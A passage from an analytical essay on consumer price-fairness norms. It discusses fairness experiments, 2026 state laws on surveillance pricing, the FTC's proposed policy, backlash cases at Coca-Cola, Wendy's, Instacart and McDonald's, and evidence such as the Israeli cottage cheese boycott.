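The later results contradict the 1986 paper less than they first appear to. In both countries the average answer was to split the saving, though the Americans wanted a larger share for the customer. A seller who passes on about half of a saving does roughly what people wanted in both surveys. A seller who keeps all of it takes a risk, especially after blaming an earlier increase on costs.

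A pricing optimizer may share savings with customers without being programmed to. In the fan example, a $2 fall in cost lowers the most profitable price by $1. The cut is exactly half the saving because the example's demand curve is a straight line. The optimizer also needs up-to-date costs to make the cut.

### How an unfair price becomes normal

Kahneman and colleagues concluded that terms people at first consider unfair can in time become the reference transaction, because a reference transaction only has to be normal, not fair. In *What Makes a Price Fair?*, Herz and Taubinsky tested this idea in three laboratory experiments with a total of 444 people.

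The main experiment involved 150 people, mostly students in Zurich. In each round a "proposer" offered a "responder" some of 100 chips, which they could later exchange for money. If the responder accepted, they split the chips as proposed; otherwise, both got nothing. A chip was worth three times as much to a proposer as to a responder.

For the first 15 rounds, some responders had two proposers competing to make a deal with them. Others competed with a second responder for a single proposer's offer. Proposers who faced competition offered an average of 78 chips, while those who faced none offered 31. The responders got used to very different treatment for reasons that had nothing to do with their own behavior.

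Everyone then played another 15 rounds in pairs, without competition. Before seeing an offer, each responder stated the smallest number of chips they would accept. Someone who insists on 40 chips is willing to lose money rather than accept 35, so the number measures how strongly people hold to their idea of a fair deal. The pairs changed at random every round, so players had little to gain from building a reputation as tough bargainers.

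In the first of these rounds, responders used to generous offers demanded 49 chips on average, and those used to poor offers demanded 36. The gap shrank as both groups gained experience of the same game, but it did not disappear. Herz and Taubinsky say in one place that it fell by about half over the 15 rounds and in another that it fell only to about 10 chips. The evidence is moderate, with only 75 responders. The gap in the first round was significant at the 5 percent level, but the average gap over all 15 rounds was significant only at the 10 percent level.

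Herz and Taubinsky used a simple model to estimate what had changed. Let r be the share of the total money to which a responder feels entitled, and let β measure how much he or she minds getting less. If β is zero, only the money matters. A responder with a positive β subtracts β times the shortfall from the value of the offer, and refuses if the result is negative. Given what the chips are worth, the smallest acceptable offer is

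300βr / (2βr + β + 1).

Experience may have changed the share of the money, r, that people considered fair. If β is 0.67 for everyone, an r of 0.4 among people used to poor offers gives about 36 chips, and an r of 0.6 among those used to generous offers gives about 49. But the results fit just as well if everyone felt entitled to half and experience changed β, which would then be 0.46 in the first group and 0.94 in the second.

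If r has fallen, people have come to accept the practice and now think a poor offer is fair. If β has fallen, they merely tolerate the practice, still thinking the offer is unfair but minding less. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, but the difference matters to a seller because customers who only tolerate a practice may leave as soon as a competitor drops it.

The other two experiments separated the effect of what people had seen from the effect of what they had earned. In one, proposers and responders swapped roles after the first 15 rounds. In the other, everyone learned the average offer in both kinds of market. Herz and Taubinsky attribute between 50 and 75 percent of the effect to what people had observed, and the rest to their own payoffs. If shoppers behave the same way, the prices they see others pay affect their idea of a fair price at least as much as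 the prices they have paid themselves. This is a problem for personalized pricing, because a customer who has always paid a high price may stop thinking it normal after seeing a friend pay less.

Herz and Taubinsky suggest that a seller who posts a high price today could make customers more willing to pay a high price later. This goes well beyond what they tested. Their subjects divided chips for little more than an hour, whereas a shopper may have bought from the same supermarket for years and can go elsewhere before becoming more willing to pay.

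### Flights, hotel rooms and rides

People seem to have grown used to changing prices for air travel, hotels and ride-hailing. Durbin and D'Innocenzio write that Americans have "grown accustomed" to them. In its proposed policy on personalized pricing, the FTC says that consumers obviously do not expect prices never to vary, citing ride fares that differ between neighborhoods.

These statements show that the practice is familiar, but neither includes survey evidence on whether travelers think it fair. Continued sales don't show that they do, because if every airline changes its fares from day to day, a traveler who resents it has nowhere else to go. In 2020, about ten years after Uber's service began, Eyster and colleagues still described riders as "outraged by Uber's surge pricing," though only as an anecdote.

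Asking new samples about the same air-fare vignette every few years would give better evidence. If the share who called changing fares unfair fell steadily, people would be accepting them. A company could also offer some travelers a choice between a fixed fare and a variable one with the same average price, and see how many would pay extra for the fixed fare. But they might do so because they dislike risk, so the company would also have to ask them why.

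Getting used to changing prices in one market does not seem to make people tolerate them in others. Many of the people who put up with changing air fares are angry at the idea of algorithms setting grocery prices. Grocery shoppers have also had little chance to get used to prices that rise at busy times. Durbin and D'Innocenzio report that researchers who tracked prices at one grocery chain found "virtually no surge pricing" after it installed electronic shelf labels.

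### The case for letting prices rise with demand

Many economists think the public is wrong to object to demand-based prices. Suppose the fan shop has 100 fans when the heat wave arrives. At $13, 130 customers want one, so 30 go without. At $16, 100 customers want one. If the shop stays at $13 and customers arrive in random order, about 23 of those 100 will miss out, and the fans they would have bought will go to people who valued them at less than $16. A higher price may also prevent hoarding and draw in more stock.

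But some of the customers who refuse to pay $16 may be short of money and live in the hottest apartments. An extra $3 will seldom decide who gets a fan, but increases in rent or the price of medicine can be large enough to exclude the people in greatest need. A limit of one fan per customer would also prevent hoarding, although it would not direct the fans to those who value them most.

The argument that higher prices increase supply depends on how quickly a shop can restock. Raising the price of fans during a heat wave doesn't immediately increase the number in the storeroom. If the shop can get more by paying for express delivery, the fairness norm allows it to pass on the added cost, so the norm obstructs new supply less than it may seem to. Still, a shop that expects to earn more in heat waves has a reason to keep extra fans through several cool summers. Customers rarely see the cost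 of that storage, and the surveys provide little evidence about whether they would agree to pay for it.

The economists' case for raising prices is stronger in ride-hailing, because a higher fare can bring more drivers onto the road within minutes. It is weaker for a fixed stock that the seller bought at the old price, such as snow shovels on the morning after a storm. A higher price then mainly changes who gets a shovel and gives the store more money.

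Who gets the money seems to matter a great deal to the public. Most of the Canadians surveyed accepted the doll auction when the proceeds went to charity, so a seller may be able to ration by price if it visibly gives up the gain. But most people preferred a queue to an auction for football tickets, which suggests that some dislike rationing by price regardless of who gets the money.

These points do little to defend personalized pricing, which companies can use even when there is no shortage. The FTC notes in its proposed policy that a monopolist who knew the most each customer would pay could charge that amount and leave customers no better off for buying. Real companies know less and usually have competitors. The agency reads the limited research as showing that personalized pricing probably raises profits and helps some consumers at the expense of others. Consumers become less likely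 to benefit as the methods get more sophisticated.

### From norm to law

Legislators and officials have written fairness norms about prices into law for centuries. Eyster and colleagues mention a Talmudic rule that capped the price of essential goods at 20 percent above cost, and officials in 18th-century Rouen who calculated the price of bread as the baker's costs plus a "modest profit". Most US states now have price-gouging laws that limit prices in emergencies such as epidemics. These laws exempt increases justified by higher costs, so they closely match the rule that the Canadians applied to snow shovels, but they apply only during the emergency.

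The laws of 2026 address personalized pricing. Maryland's Protection From Predatory Pricing Act bans "dynamic pricing", which it defines as setting a personalized price for a consumer based on that consumer's personal data, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). The definition does not cover changing everyone's price when demand rises, which is the usual meaning of the term.

New Jersey's Fair Price Protection Act forbids companies to charge consumers different prices for groceries based on their personal data (Inside Privacy, *New Jersey Enacts Ban on Surveillance Pricing*, 2026). New Jersey is the first state to let consumers sue over surveillance pricing, and the act also stops stores from introducing new electronic shelf labels for a year (Skadden, 2026). Connecticut's ban covers retail sellers in general, not only groceries.

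| State | Governor signed | Takes effect | Sellers or goods covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maryland | April 28, 2026 | October 1, 2026 | Food stores of at least 15,000 square feet, and delivery services |
| Connecticut | May 27 and June 4, 2026 | October 1, 2026 or July 1, 2027 | Retail sellers and delivery services |
| New Jersey | July 23, 2026 | August 1, 2027, for most provisions | Groceries |

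Connecticut's governor signed two bills that affect pricing, and they have different effective dates. The pricing provisions of the first, a broad privacy law, take effect on October 1, 2026, according to Inside Privacy (2026). The second, which deals with personalized pricing, takes effect on July 1, 2027, according to Consumer Reports. A retailer in the state may want to ask a lawyer which date applies to it.

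More laws may follow. New York's legislature passed a ban on surveillance pricing in June and sent it to Governor Kathy Hochul (Campbell, 2026, *NY lawmakers vote to ban ‘surveillance pricing,’ but digital price tags survive*). On December 1, the state's Business Council was still urging a veto, arguing that the bill would also curb personalized discounts (Bolt, 2026, *NYS Surveillance Pricing bill could limit discounts; Business Council urges veto*).

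Maryland and New Jersey have tried to avoid that problem with exceptions for certain loyalty discounts and other promotions. The Maryland Department of Legislative Services' *Fiscal and Policy Note* (2026) describes a ban on using personal data to set a *higher* price for food. The ban fits the judgment of the Canadians, who objected much more to a surcharge than to the loss of a discount. But a store could in principle raise its list price and send discounts to everyone except the shoppers it expects to pay full price. Consumer Reports complained that the Maryland law had too many loopholes and weak enforcement.

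These laws target charging one customer more, the kind of pricing that people disliked most in the 1986 study. That does not prove that the fairness norm produced them, since concern about privacy and food costs also played a part, as did labor unions. In New Jersey's announcement of its act, an official of the food workers' union UFCW praised the pause on electronic labels as a protection for workers as well as shoppers.

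The FTC's proposed policy depends even more directly on what customers are used to. If they reasonably expect that a price does not depend on their personal data, a company that personalizes it should clearly disclose that it does so, the basis for the price and the types of data used. A company that doesn't is likely to be acting unfairly or deceptively under federal law. The duty to disclose would weaken in a market where customers came to expect personalized prices, but a company that hides the practice can hardly argue that its customers expected it.

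The FTC's commissioners approved the proposal 2–0 in August and took comments until September 25, according to DLA Piper's *FTC seeks comment on proposed enforcement policy statement regarding personalized pricing* (2026). The FTC appears not to have issued a final version by early December. Even a final version would be guidance "with no independent legal force", according to Truth on the Market's *Fine Print for Every Price* (2026), so the FTC would still have to prove each case under existing law.

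Neither the state acts nor the FTC's proposal would stop a seller from raising a price for everyone in response to higher demand. A Maryland supermarket can charge every shopper more for strawberries before a holiday weekend without breaking the new act, though most of Maxwell's students would probably have called the increase unfair.

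## What past backlashes show about which rule was broken

Coca-Cola and Wendy's both angered the public by talking about charging everyone more when demand is high, which is usually legal. Instacart and McDonald's angered the public with prices that differed between shoppers or neighborhoods. Press accounts of such episodes tend not to distinguish between what the company planned, what it said and what customers paid. Separating these makes it easier to tell which of the rules from the Canadian surveys the company broke, and whether its reply addressed that rule.

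### Coca-Cola's vending machine, 1999

In October 1999 Douglas Ivester, Coca-Cola's chairman and chief executive, told the Brazilian magazine *Veja* about a vending machine that could charge more in hot weather. According to CNNfn's *Coke price rises with heat* (1999), he presented the machine as a way to reconcile supply and demand, and called Coke "a product whose utility varies from moment to moment". The South China Morning Post's *Coke left looking dumb over smart-vendor tests* reports that he also said people want a cold drink more in the summer heat, "so it is fair that it should be more expensive", and that the machine would only make the process automatic.

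*Veja* publishes in Portuguese, so English-speaking readers saw a translation, but the argument would be clear in any wording. Ivester justified a higher price solely by higher demand and mentioned no extra cost. Most of the Canadians surveyed had condemned a hardware store for doing the same with snow shovels, and Ivester had defended the practice using the public's own word, "fair".

The machine's operator, who would have controlled it by wireless, could also have cut the price when business was slack. But in the remarks the two outlets quoted, Ivester talked only about increases.

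Coca-Cola said that none of the machines were in use. A spokesman, Rob Baskin, said the company's plans for the technology were not about raising the price, which was "something we don't see happening any time soon, if ever". The company then denied any plan to vary prices and said it was exploring technology to keep machines stocked and support promotions. None of these replies addressed Ivester's argument, so a customer could reasonably conclude that the company still thought hot-weather pricing was fair and had merely put it off.

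A spokesman for PepsiCo said that machines that raise prices in hot weather "exploit consumers". He had an obvious interest in saying so, but he was also counting on cola drinkers to agree. A rival can use a fairness norm this way at almost no cost if it is willing to keep its own prices steady.

### Wendy's menu boards, 2024

On an earnings call on February 15, 2024, Wendy's chief executive, Kirk Tanner, told investors that the hamburger chain planned to test "dynamic pricing". Public criticism began only about eleven days later, when news outlets picked up the plan. Many of them called it "surge pricing", although Wendy's never said it would charge more at lunchtime. Fortune (2024) quotes a Bloomberg columnist who called dynamic pricing in fast food "exploitative" and Senator Elizabeth Warren, who called it "price gouging plain and simple".

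Late on February 27 the company said the media had misconstrued its remarks. It said new digital menu boards would make it easier to change which items a restaurant featured, and that it "would not raise prices when our customers are visiting us most".

The public record does not show whether Wendy's had planned peak prices and then dropped them, or had used "dynamic pricing" loosely to mean something milder, such as cheaper burgers in the middle of the afternoon. Tanner's phrase did not indicate whether prices would rise or fall, or why, so people assumed Wendy's would take advantage of the lunch rush and judged the plan on that basis.

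On that understanding, Wendy's broke the same rule as Coca-Cola, but at lunchtime rather than in hot weather. The lunch hour is not an emergency, so the objection can't have been only to profiting from hardship. Wendy's also answered the objection more directly than Coca-Cola did. It named the practice people objected to and ruled it out, and any customer who ate there at noon could check that it kept its promise.

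### Why sales records could not have warned either company

Wendy's later told Reuters that it never implemented dynamic pricing, so no customer paid a peak price. Coca-Cola's case is slightly less certain because Ivester said the machine had been tested in Japan, while the company said none were in use. But engineers can test a machine without selling drinks from it, and neither account mentions anyone paying more for a Coke on a hot day, so probably nobody did.

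A pricing optimizer at either company would have learned from sales records that contained no hot-day or lunchtime surcharges. If anything, those records supported the plan, because people buy more cold drinks in hot weather at the usual price and hamburger restaurants fill up at noon. A demand model would recommend charging more in both cases, and extra years of the same data would only strengthen that recommendation.

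Both companies could have run a quiet pilot first. It would have shown how thirsty people at the machine respond to a more expensive can, but not how millions of others respond to a news story about it. Instacart had far more test data than any pilot would have produced, and its tests still ended with the company publicly backing down.

### Instacart's hidden price tests, 2025

Instacart sells groceries online for chains such as Safeway and Costco. In 2022 it bought Eversight, a company whose software tests prices on shoppers. Groundwork Collaborative's *Same Cart Different Price* (2025) quotes Instacart's description of the method: "End shoppers are not aware that they're in an experiment." Each shopper saw altered prices on only a few products, and Instacart called the changes negligible. The company told retailers that the software could raise a store's sales by 1 to 3 percent and the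 extra profit on each additional sale by 2 to 5 percent.

Groundwork Collaborative, an advocacy group, investigated the tests with Consumer Reports and More Perfect Union, a nonprofit journalism organization. In September 2025 they ran five sessions, four by video call and one in a conference room. Volunteers opened Instacart at the same time, chose the same store and filled their carts with the same 18 to 20 items. They took screenshots of the prices without buying anything.

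Accounts of the sample differ because 437 people sent in prices, but the researchers analyzed only 193 files after removing incomplete or incorrect ones. GMA's *Instacart responds to new report on grocery store price experiments* (2025) gives the smaller figure, as "nearly 200", while two of the investigators, Gardner and Gedye (2026), give both in *Same Cart, Different Price*. The researchers discarded more than half the files, usually for mundane problems such as a missing screenshot or the wrong size of cereal box. Discarding them is unlikely to have created price differences among the people who remained.

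The differences were large enough for shoppers to notice if they compared screens. Almost three-quarters of the items had more than one price, and some had five. For items with more than one price, the highest was on average 13 percent above the lowest. The biggest gap was 23 percent, on a box of corn flakes that cost $2.99 for some shoppers and $3.69 for others. Basket totals varied less, by about 7 percent on average.

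Groundwork Collaborative estimates that the differences could amount to about $1,200 a year, or 7 percent of what Instacart says a family of four spends on groceries. These two figures are weaker evidence because they compare a family that always gets the most expensive basket with one that always gets the cheapest. If Instacart reshuffled its groups from time to time, few families would come close to either extreme.

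Gardner and Gedye also contrast Instacart's claim that most shoppers saw the standard price with their own finding that 92 percent "paid more than lowest price". Participants in the investigation saw prices but did not pay them. Both statements can be true, because the standard price need not be the lowest. If shoppers were spread evenly over eight basket totals, 87.5 percent would see a total above the lowest.

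The evidence doesn't support the claim that Instacart broke the rule against charging a customer more because that customer is unlikely to leave, the practice the Canadians disliked most. Instacart said that it assigned shoppers to groups at random and used no personal data. The investigators checked whether age, race, gender, income or past use of Instacart predicted the prices, and found only small differences that chance could explain. But with a sample of 193, they could have missed a modest effect, and Eversight's patents describe using purchase history and household income. Instacart replied that the patents use broad language to keep its options open.

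Instacart broke a simpler rule. Shoppers expect everyone to pay the same price for the same item in the same store at the same time. The closest question in the 1986 Canadian survey was about a grocery chain that charged more in a town where it had no competitor. That question involved neither chance nor secrecy, so the survey doesn't show how many people would consider it unfair to secretly assign prices at random, as Instacart in effect did.

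Instacart also showed shoppers different regular prices for the same discounted item. In one test, every shopper saw saltines at $3.99, but the crossed-out "original" price was $5.93, $5.99 or $6.69. The difference didn't change what anyone paid, but it undermines the discount framing that made the car dealer's increase more acceptable, because the same crackers can't have three regular prices at once.

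Instacart first defended its price tests by saying that it used no personal data. That answered the accusation of personalized pricing, but not the complaint of a shopper who had just learned that someone else was offered the same corn flakes for 70 cents less. Instacart ended the program on December 22, twelve days after GMA covered the investigation. AP's *Instacart ends a program that tested how much shoppers would pay* (2025) describes the program as a way to help retailers learn what prices customers would accept. Consumer Reports' *Instacart Stops Pricing Tests on Its Platform Amid Outrage From Customers* credits the joint investigation with the reversal.

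Unlike Coca-Cola and Wendy's, Instacart had a record of what customers did at the test prices, but it had no better warning of a backlash than they did. A shopper who saw corn flakes at $3.69 could compare that with last month's price but not with the $2.99 shown to another shopper. The tests measured how people responded to a price without knowing that others were offered a lower one, which is what they would most object to, so the tests could look successful until shoppers compared screenshots.

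### McDonald's and what each neighborhood will pay, 2026

A Reuters investigation published on September 29, 2026, and carried by RNZ as *Inside McDonald's push to have AI price your Big Mac* (2026), describes the software that recommends menu prices to McDonald's restaurants. The software analyzes millions of daily transactions and produces what the company calls "the optimal price" for each item at each of nearly 14,000 US restaurants. Reuters saw screenshots in which the software rated a restaurant's customers as moderately sensitive to price, based partly on "customer willingness to pay in your area".

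Three McDonald's franchisees said the engine had widened price differences between nearby restaurants, and five said the company had pressured them to use its pricing tools. Reuters found a Big Mac listed in McDonald's app for $5.69 at one restaurant in Fresno, California, and for $6.89, or 21 percent more, at another two miles away. McDonald's itself runs both restaurants, so franchisees' pricing decisions don't explain the gap, but Reuters could not establish whether the engine had caused it.

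McDonald's called the reporting "speculative and uninformed". It said that the engine is "a tool, not a mandate", that costs vary between restaurants, and that restaurants a few miles apart can be in different markets. It also said that the recommendations do not depend on who the customer is.

If that is right, McDonald's has not done what the landlord did to his tenant, since everyone who walks into a given restaurant sees the same menu. The grocery chain is the better comparison, and there fairness depends on the reason for the higher price, which customers can't see. If the second Fresno restaurant pays 21 percent more to supply a Big Mac, perhaps because of its rent, most people would probably accept the higher price, as they accepted the grocer's price increase on lettuce. If it charges more only because its customers are willing to pay more, most people would probably object. The screenshots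 suggest that willingness to pay has some influence on the recommendations, but they don't show how much.

After a lawsuit in October, McDonald's said that franchisees set its menu prices and AI does not, as *McDonald's sued over AI tool that recommends prices to US franchisees* reported (Durbin, 2026). This was the company's most prominent reply, but a customer paying $6.89 still wants to know why the burger costs more there, whoever sets the price. The company's remark about local costs begins to answer that, and figures would make it more convincing.

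Critics of McDonald's have used what it told investors. Groundwork Collaborative's *Reinventing the McRipoff* (2026) quotes an executive who said in 2023 that the pricing tools let McDonald's "price at a level that the consumer will accept". She was president of its company-operated international markets, so the remark may not describe US practice. The group also quotes the chief executive, Chris Kempczinski, who said in August 2026 that "pricing non-compliance" is part of franchisee reviews, which is hard to reconcile with the tools being purely optional.

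Reuters reported that in recent months the engine had recommended more cautious prices and some cuts, which annoyed franchisees. They disagree with headquarters because it earns most of its money from a percentage of each restaurant's revenue, while the franchisee keeps what remains after wages, rent and ingredients. The fan shop's revenue is highest at $10 and its profit at $13, so a headquarters that took a share of revenue would want the lower price.

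The dispute has since become mainly a legal one. The October suit alleges that the tool breaks antitrust law by sharing private sales data among franchisees who may compete. The plaintiff had noticed price differences between McDonald's restaurants near his home in Illinois. According to Cunningham (2026), in *US lawmakers, in letter, question McDonald’s CEO about algorithmic pricing practices*, by early November there was a second suit, and Senator Warren and four House Democrats had written to Kempczinski. They asked whether the tools use data from the loyalty program and whether they help franchisees collude. They wanted an answer by November 16, and McDonald's does not seem to have published one.

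Collusion is a separate complaint from unfairness. Restaurants could coordinate on a price that tracks their costs exactly, which would violate antitrust law but might bother few diners. A single restaurant could charge as much as local customers will pay without coordinating with anyone. The lawmakers make both complaints in their letter, so a company that defeats the collusion claim will not have answered the complaint about unfairness.

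Sales figures can't yet show whether customers care. Durbin (2026) reported in *McDonald's US foot traffic falls as more customers struggle* that US sales at established McDonald's restaurants fell 0.2 percent in the third quarter. But the quarter ended the day after the Reuters story, and visits to US fast-food restaurants overall fell 2.6 percent.

### How the public learned each company's reason

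Customers usually have to guess why a price went up, but in these episodes the companies mostly gave the reason themselves. Ivester explained it to a magazine, and Tanner used a term that people took as an explanation. Instacart described its unwitting shoppers on a web page meant for retailers, and McDonald's put "willingness to pay" on a screen meant for franchisees.

Most of these words were meant for investors or business customers, who like to hear that a company knows what people will pay. A consumer who reads the same sentence will take it to mean that the price has nothing to do with cost. Anyone who writes the labels and reports in a pricing system should therefore expect consumers to read them eventually. If the system does charge whatever people will bear, better wording would not help much, because it would also be misleading.

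### The Coca-Cola and Wendy's plans as survey questions

Kahneman and colleagues published their results 13 years before Ivester's interview. To see what those results would have predicted, we can rewrite the two plans as vignettes and look up the answers to the most similar questions they asked. The prices below are invented because neither company announced any.

| Rewritten plan | Most similar earlier question | Unfair |
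|---|---|---|
| A machine normally sells cola for $1. On a hot day the owner charges $1.25 because more people want a cold drink. | Snow shovels after a storm | 82% |
| The same | Scarce apples, with other varieties on sale | 63% |
| A restaurant normally sells a burger for $6. From noon to one it charges $7 because that is its busiest hour. | $5 extra for a Saturday night reservation | A majority |
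| The same | Maxwell's question about an ordinary rise in demand | 69% |
| A machine normally sells cola for $1 and takes 25 cents off in cool weather. On a hot day the price returns to $1. | Car dealer who withdraws a discount | 42% |

The hot-day cola resembles the snow shovels because the weather creates the need, and the apples because a thirsty person can usually find something else to drink. A sensible forecast is therefore that between 63 and 82 percent of people would call the plan unfair. Even 63 percent would be a majority after allowing for sampling error.

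The Saturday reservation closely matches the Wendy's case because both involve a restaurant, a busy time and no increase in the restaurant's costs, but the only exact percentage comes from Maxwell's small group of students. Both plans fail by a clear margin. An executive could have predicted this in an afternoon from published papers, without any data on hot-weather or lunchtime prices.

Coca-Cola's machine could also have carried out the plan in the last row. Cola costs 25 cents more in hot weather than in cool, but no customer pays more than the normal dollar. The forecast falls to 42 percent, and it might be lower still, because the car buyers in that question had come to expect the discount and these customers might not. The company would earn less on each can in cool weather and would need to sell enough extra cans to make up for it. The plan would fail if the company first raised the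 normal price to $1.25 and then took 25 cents off in cool weather, because regular customers would remember paying a dollar on hot days.

None of the earlier questions involved a machine that changes its own price. People may judge an automatic increase more harshly than one a shopkeeper chooses, or they may mind it less because no person seems to be taking advantage of them.

### Why two correct forecasts prove little

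The forecasts come from someone who already knew what happened, and hindsight makes it easy to choose whichever "similar" question fits, the one with 42 percent or the one with 82 percent. Two cases are also very little evidence. If the rules were useless and 60 percent of all pricing plans broke them at random, both of these plans would still break them 36 percent of the time.

Selection is a more serious problem. The Coca-Cola and Wendy's pricing plans are famous only because they went badly. If 200 pricing plans broke a rule in a year and 10 of them caused a national outcry, anyone who studied the 10 outcries would find a broken rule every time. But a manager wants to know how often breaking a rule causes an outcry, which in this example is 5 percent of the time. The real figure is unknown, because plans that nobody complained about leave little trace.

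Many practices that break the same rules have survived. Airlines, hotels and ride-hailing companies have charged more at busy times for years. McDonald's says it has used an AI-enhanced pricing tool for more than a decade, while Reuters traces one back to at least 2019. Either way, customers could see different prices in different restaurants for years before the tool became a national story.

It isn't clear why some plans cause an outcry and others don't. The four episodes suggest that an outcry is more likely when the plan involves a household name, a cheap product whose usual price everyone knows, and an embarrassing quotation. But reporters are drawn to stories with these features, so the pattern may come from which plans they chose to cover.

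The outcome is also hard to measure. The Canadian percentages describe a whole population, while the evidence of a backlash against Wendy's consists of a rival's spokesman, a columnist, a senator and the company's own retreat. The critics may have spoken for most customers or only for a vocal minority. Wendy's executives may have backed down because of the unpleasant publicity, whatever most customers thought.

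A fairer test would cover every planned pricing change that large retailers and restaurant chains mention on their earnings calls in one year, not just the ones that became scandals. People who don't know what happened next would match each plan to a survey question and forecast the public reaction. Researchers would then count the complaints, news coverage and reversals that followed each plan. If plans that the rules allow caused trouble as often as plans they forbid, the rules would be of little use for predicting backlash.

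Even then, the test would mostly measure disapproval. Coca-Cola and Wendy's gave up before selling anything at the disputed prices, so their cases don't show whether customers would have stopped buying. The one case that does include sales suggests that customers kept buying. In 2023 a McDonald's on a Connecticut turnpike caused widespread outrage online by charging about $18 for a Big Mac meal. The franchisee, who is suing McDonald's and says that its tool suggested the price, stated in a court filing that it "caused no loss of sales" at his restaurant. He has an interest in the case, and Reuters could not establish what the tool had recommended. But his claim about sales is plausible, because drivers on a turnpike have few other places to eat and most of the people who were angry would never have stopped there. If they bought less at a McDonald's closer to home, his accounts would not show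 the loss.

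## Estimating what a breach costs the seller

Any price increase reduces sales, even one that everybody thinks is fair, so the cost of breaking a fairness norm is only the additional loss. Suppose a 10 percent increase cuts sales by 25 percent, and a well-justified increase of the same size would have cut them by 20 percent. Unfairness then accounts for five percentage points of the loss. Very few studies measure that difference, and a seller cannot estimate lost sales from angry headlines.

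### What people say they would do

In one of the 1986 telephone surveys, Kahneman and colleagues asked about a drugstore that raised its prices while a competitor was temporarily closed, and 68 percent of respondents said they would switch to another drugstore five minutes further away. In a separate sample, 69 percent said they would leave a convenient store that discriminated against its older workers.

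If 68 percent of customers left, the store would have to earn more than three times as much on each remaining sale to keep the same profit, and hardly any price increase would be worth making. But respondents did not have to make the extra trip. The figure also includes people who would go five minutes further for a lower price whatever the reason for the increase, and they can't be separated out because there was no second version in which the store's costs had risen.

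In a survey about a 25-cent cash machine fee, cited by Eyster and colleagues, 52 percent of people who thought the fee unfair said they were likely to switch banks, compared with 35 percent of the others. The estimated effect of perceived unfairness is therefore 17 percentage points, not 52. This estimate is very rough because only 40 people took part. If they split about evenly between the two groups, the gap amounts to three or four people. Those who called the fee unfair may also have disliked their bank already.

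People will also give up a little of their own money to punish unfairness. In laboratory experiments that Kahneman and colleagues describe, most participants gave up $2 rather than accept an unfair division of $10. About three-quarters of a group of students gave up $1 each by choosing to split $10 equally with a stranger who had treated someone else fairly, rather than split $12 equally with one who had not.

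In *Estimating the Distaste for Price Gouging with Incentivized Consumer Reports*, Holz, Jiménez-Durán and Laguna-Müggenburg (2024) found that more than 75 percent of their subjects paid to report sellers who had raised the price of personal protective equipment, even when other people were willing to buy at that price. In the 34 US states that prohibit price increases during emergencies, a report can lead to an investigation, so a seller can face one even without losing customers.

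Public anger also does not always reduce sales. When remarks by the chief executive of the food company Goya led to calls for a boycott, supporters urged people to buy more, and sales rose 22 percent over two weeks. Kellogg Insight's *How Much Do Boycotts Affect a Company's Bottom Line?* reports that Latinos, the brand's most valuable customers, did not cut their purchases, although prominent Latino figures backed the boycott. The dispute was not about prices, and a price increase is unlikely to attract supporters. Still, a manager who relied on the number of calls for a boycott to predict Goya's sales would have expected them to fall.

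### What catalog customers did

The field study closest to an unfair price increase is Anderson and Simester's (2008) *Does Demand Fall When Customers Perceive That Prices Are Unfair*, which analyzed a large test in which a mail-order company charged more for larger sizes of women's clothes. Customers who needed those sizes reacted badly to being charged more than customers who bought small ones, and further investigation suggested that they thought the difference was unfair. Overall, the higher prices reduced gross profit by 6 to 8 percent.

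This is a measured loss of profit, so it is much better evidence than a stated intention. But the loss came from charging some customers more than others, not from raising a price over time. Clothing size is also a sensitive subject, so the same premium on a larger tin of paint might cause no resentment.

A second experiment, which followed customers for much longer, tested how people respond when they buy something and later see the same retailer selling it for less. For *Price Stickiness and Customer Antagonism*, Anderson and Simester (2010) worked with a retailer and more than 50,000 of its customers for 28 months. According to Time, the researchers sent out test catalogs with markdowns averaging 62 percent in one version and 34 percent in the other. Among customers who had earlier paid full price, those who received the deeper discounts placed nearly 15 percent fewer orders, and 34 percent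 of them ordered nothing, compared with 27 percent of those who received the shallower discounts.

The effect was largest among people who had bought most recently and at the highest prices. Average revenue from these customers fell by more than $90. Many stopped buying anything from the company, even products whose prices had not changed, and the effect lasted for the whole 28 months. The company's profit fell by about $155,000, which is only about $3 for each customer in the experiment, but most of the harm came from its most valuable customers. A second company in a different product category produced similar results.

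A price cut upset these customers, so the experiment does not show how they would have reacted to an increase. It does show that resentment over a price can last more than two years and spread to other products. A pricing optimizer that often raises and lowers prices will keep creating customers who bought at a high price and then saw it fall.

Time magazine suggests another explanation, that some shoppers take a deep discount as a sign of poor quality, but Anderson and Simester say they ruled out the alternatives. The result may not apply to every customer. In their earlier catalog experiments, deeper discounts reduced later purchases by established customers but increased them among first-time customers. A company that looked only at the average could miss the drop in purchases by its established customers.

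There is less evidence on personalized prices. The laboratory study *Behavioral reactions to price discrimination* found that customers were less likely to buy when a seller charged them more than someone else, but that price differences did not generally antagonize them. Sellers in the experiment tended to avoid charging different prices when everyone could see the prices.

### Israel's cottage cheese boycott

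A boycott in Israel gives the most detailed record of what customers and sellers do when a price increase goes too far. In July 2006 the government stopped controlling the price of cottage cheese, a staple food there. By May 2011 the price of a 250-gram tub had risen 43 percent, from about 5 shekels to about 7. More expensive milk explained part of the increase, but the price of cottage cheese did not fall when the price of milk began to fall at the end of 2008.

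On June 14, 2011, a Facebook event called for a boycott of cottage cheese, and more than 105,000 people had joined it by the end of the month. The average price fell 24 percent within two days. In *Consumers’ activism*, Hendel, Lach and Spiegel (2017) used daily records from 1,127 stores to estimate how much people would normally have bought at the lower price. They found that sales at the start of the boycott would have been 30 percent higher without it, a gap that closed in about six weeks. Because the price had dropped, recorded sales fell only slightly, which could have led a manager to think the boycott had failed.

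Customers also became more sensitive to price and much more willing to switch brands. The price elasticity of one brand rose from 3.6 to 4.7 and that of another from 4.3 to 5.1, while the third stayed close to 1.6. These changes would have justified price cuts of about 8 and 5 percent for the first two brands and none for the third. But the prices of all three fell by about 24 percent and were still low more than six years later.

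Hendel and colleagues attribute the rest of the cut to fear that the boycott would spread to other products or lead to new regulation or lawsuits. Using a model and outside information about one brand's costs, they estimate that after the boycott the companies set prices as if their cost per unit were 18 percent lower than it was. So in this case the loss of sales was brief, and the sellers' fear of further trouble kept the price down.

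According to press reports, consultants advised Tnuva, the market leader, in 2008 to raise prices by at least 15 percent because demand was inelastic, meaning that sales responded little to price. Tnuva's chief economist warned that an increase was "liable to blow up in their faces". The consultants may have been right about how shoppers responded to price in 2008, but they didn't account for how the public would react to the company itself.

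One famous boycott of a staple sold by three large dairies and protected by high import tariffs can't show what usually happens, because most products are less conspicuous and most shoppers have more alternatives.

### A demand curve with fairness in it

Eyster and colleagues offer a way to include the reaction in the demand curve itself. In their model, the quantity that customers buy is

Y = P^(−ε) · F^(ε−1).

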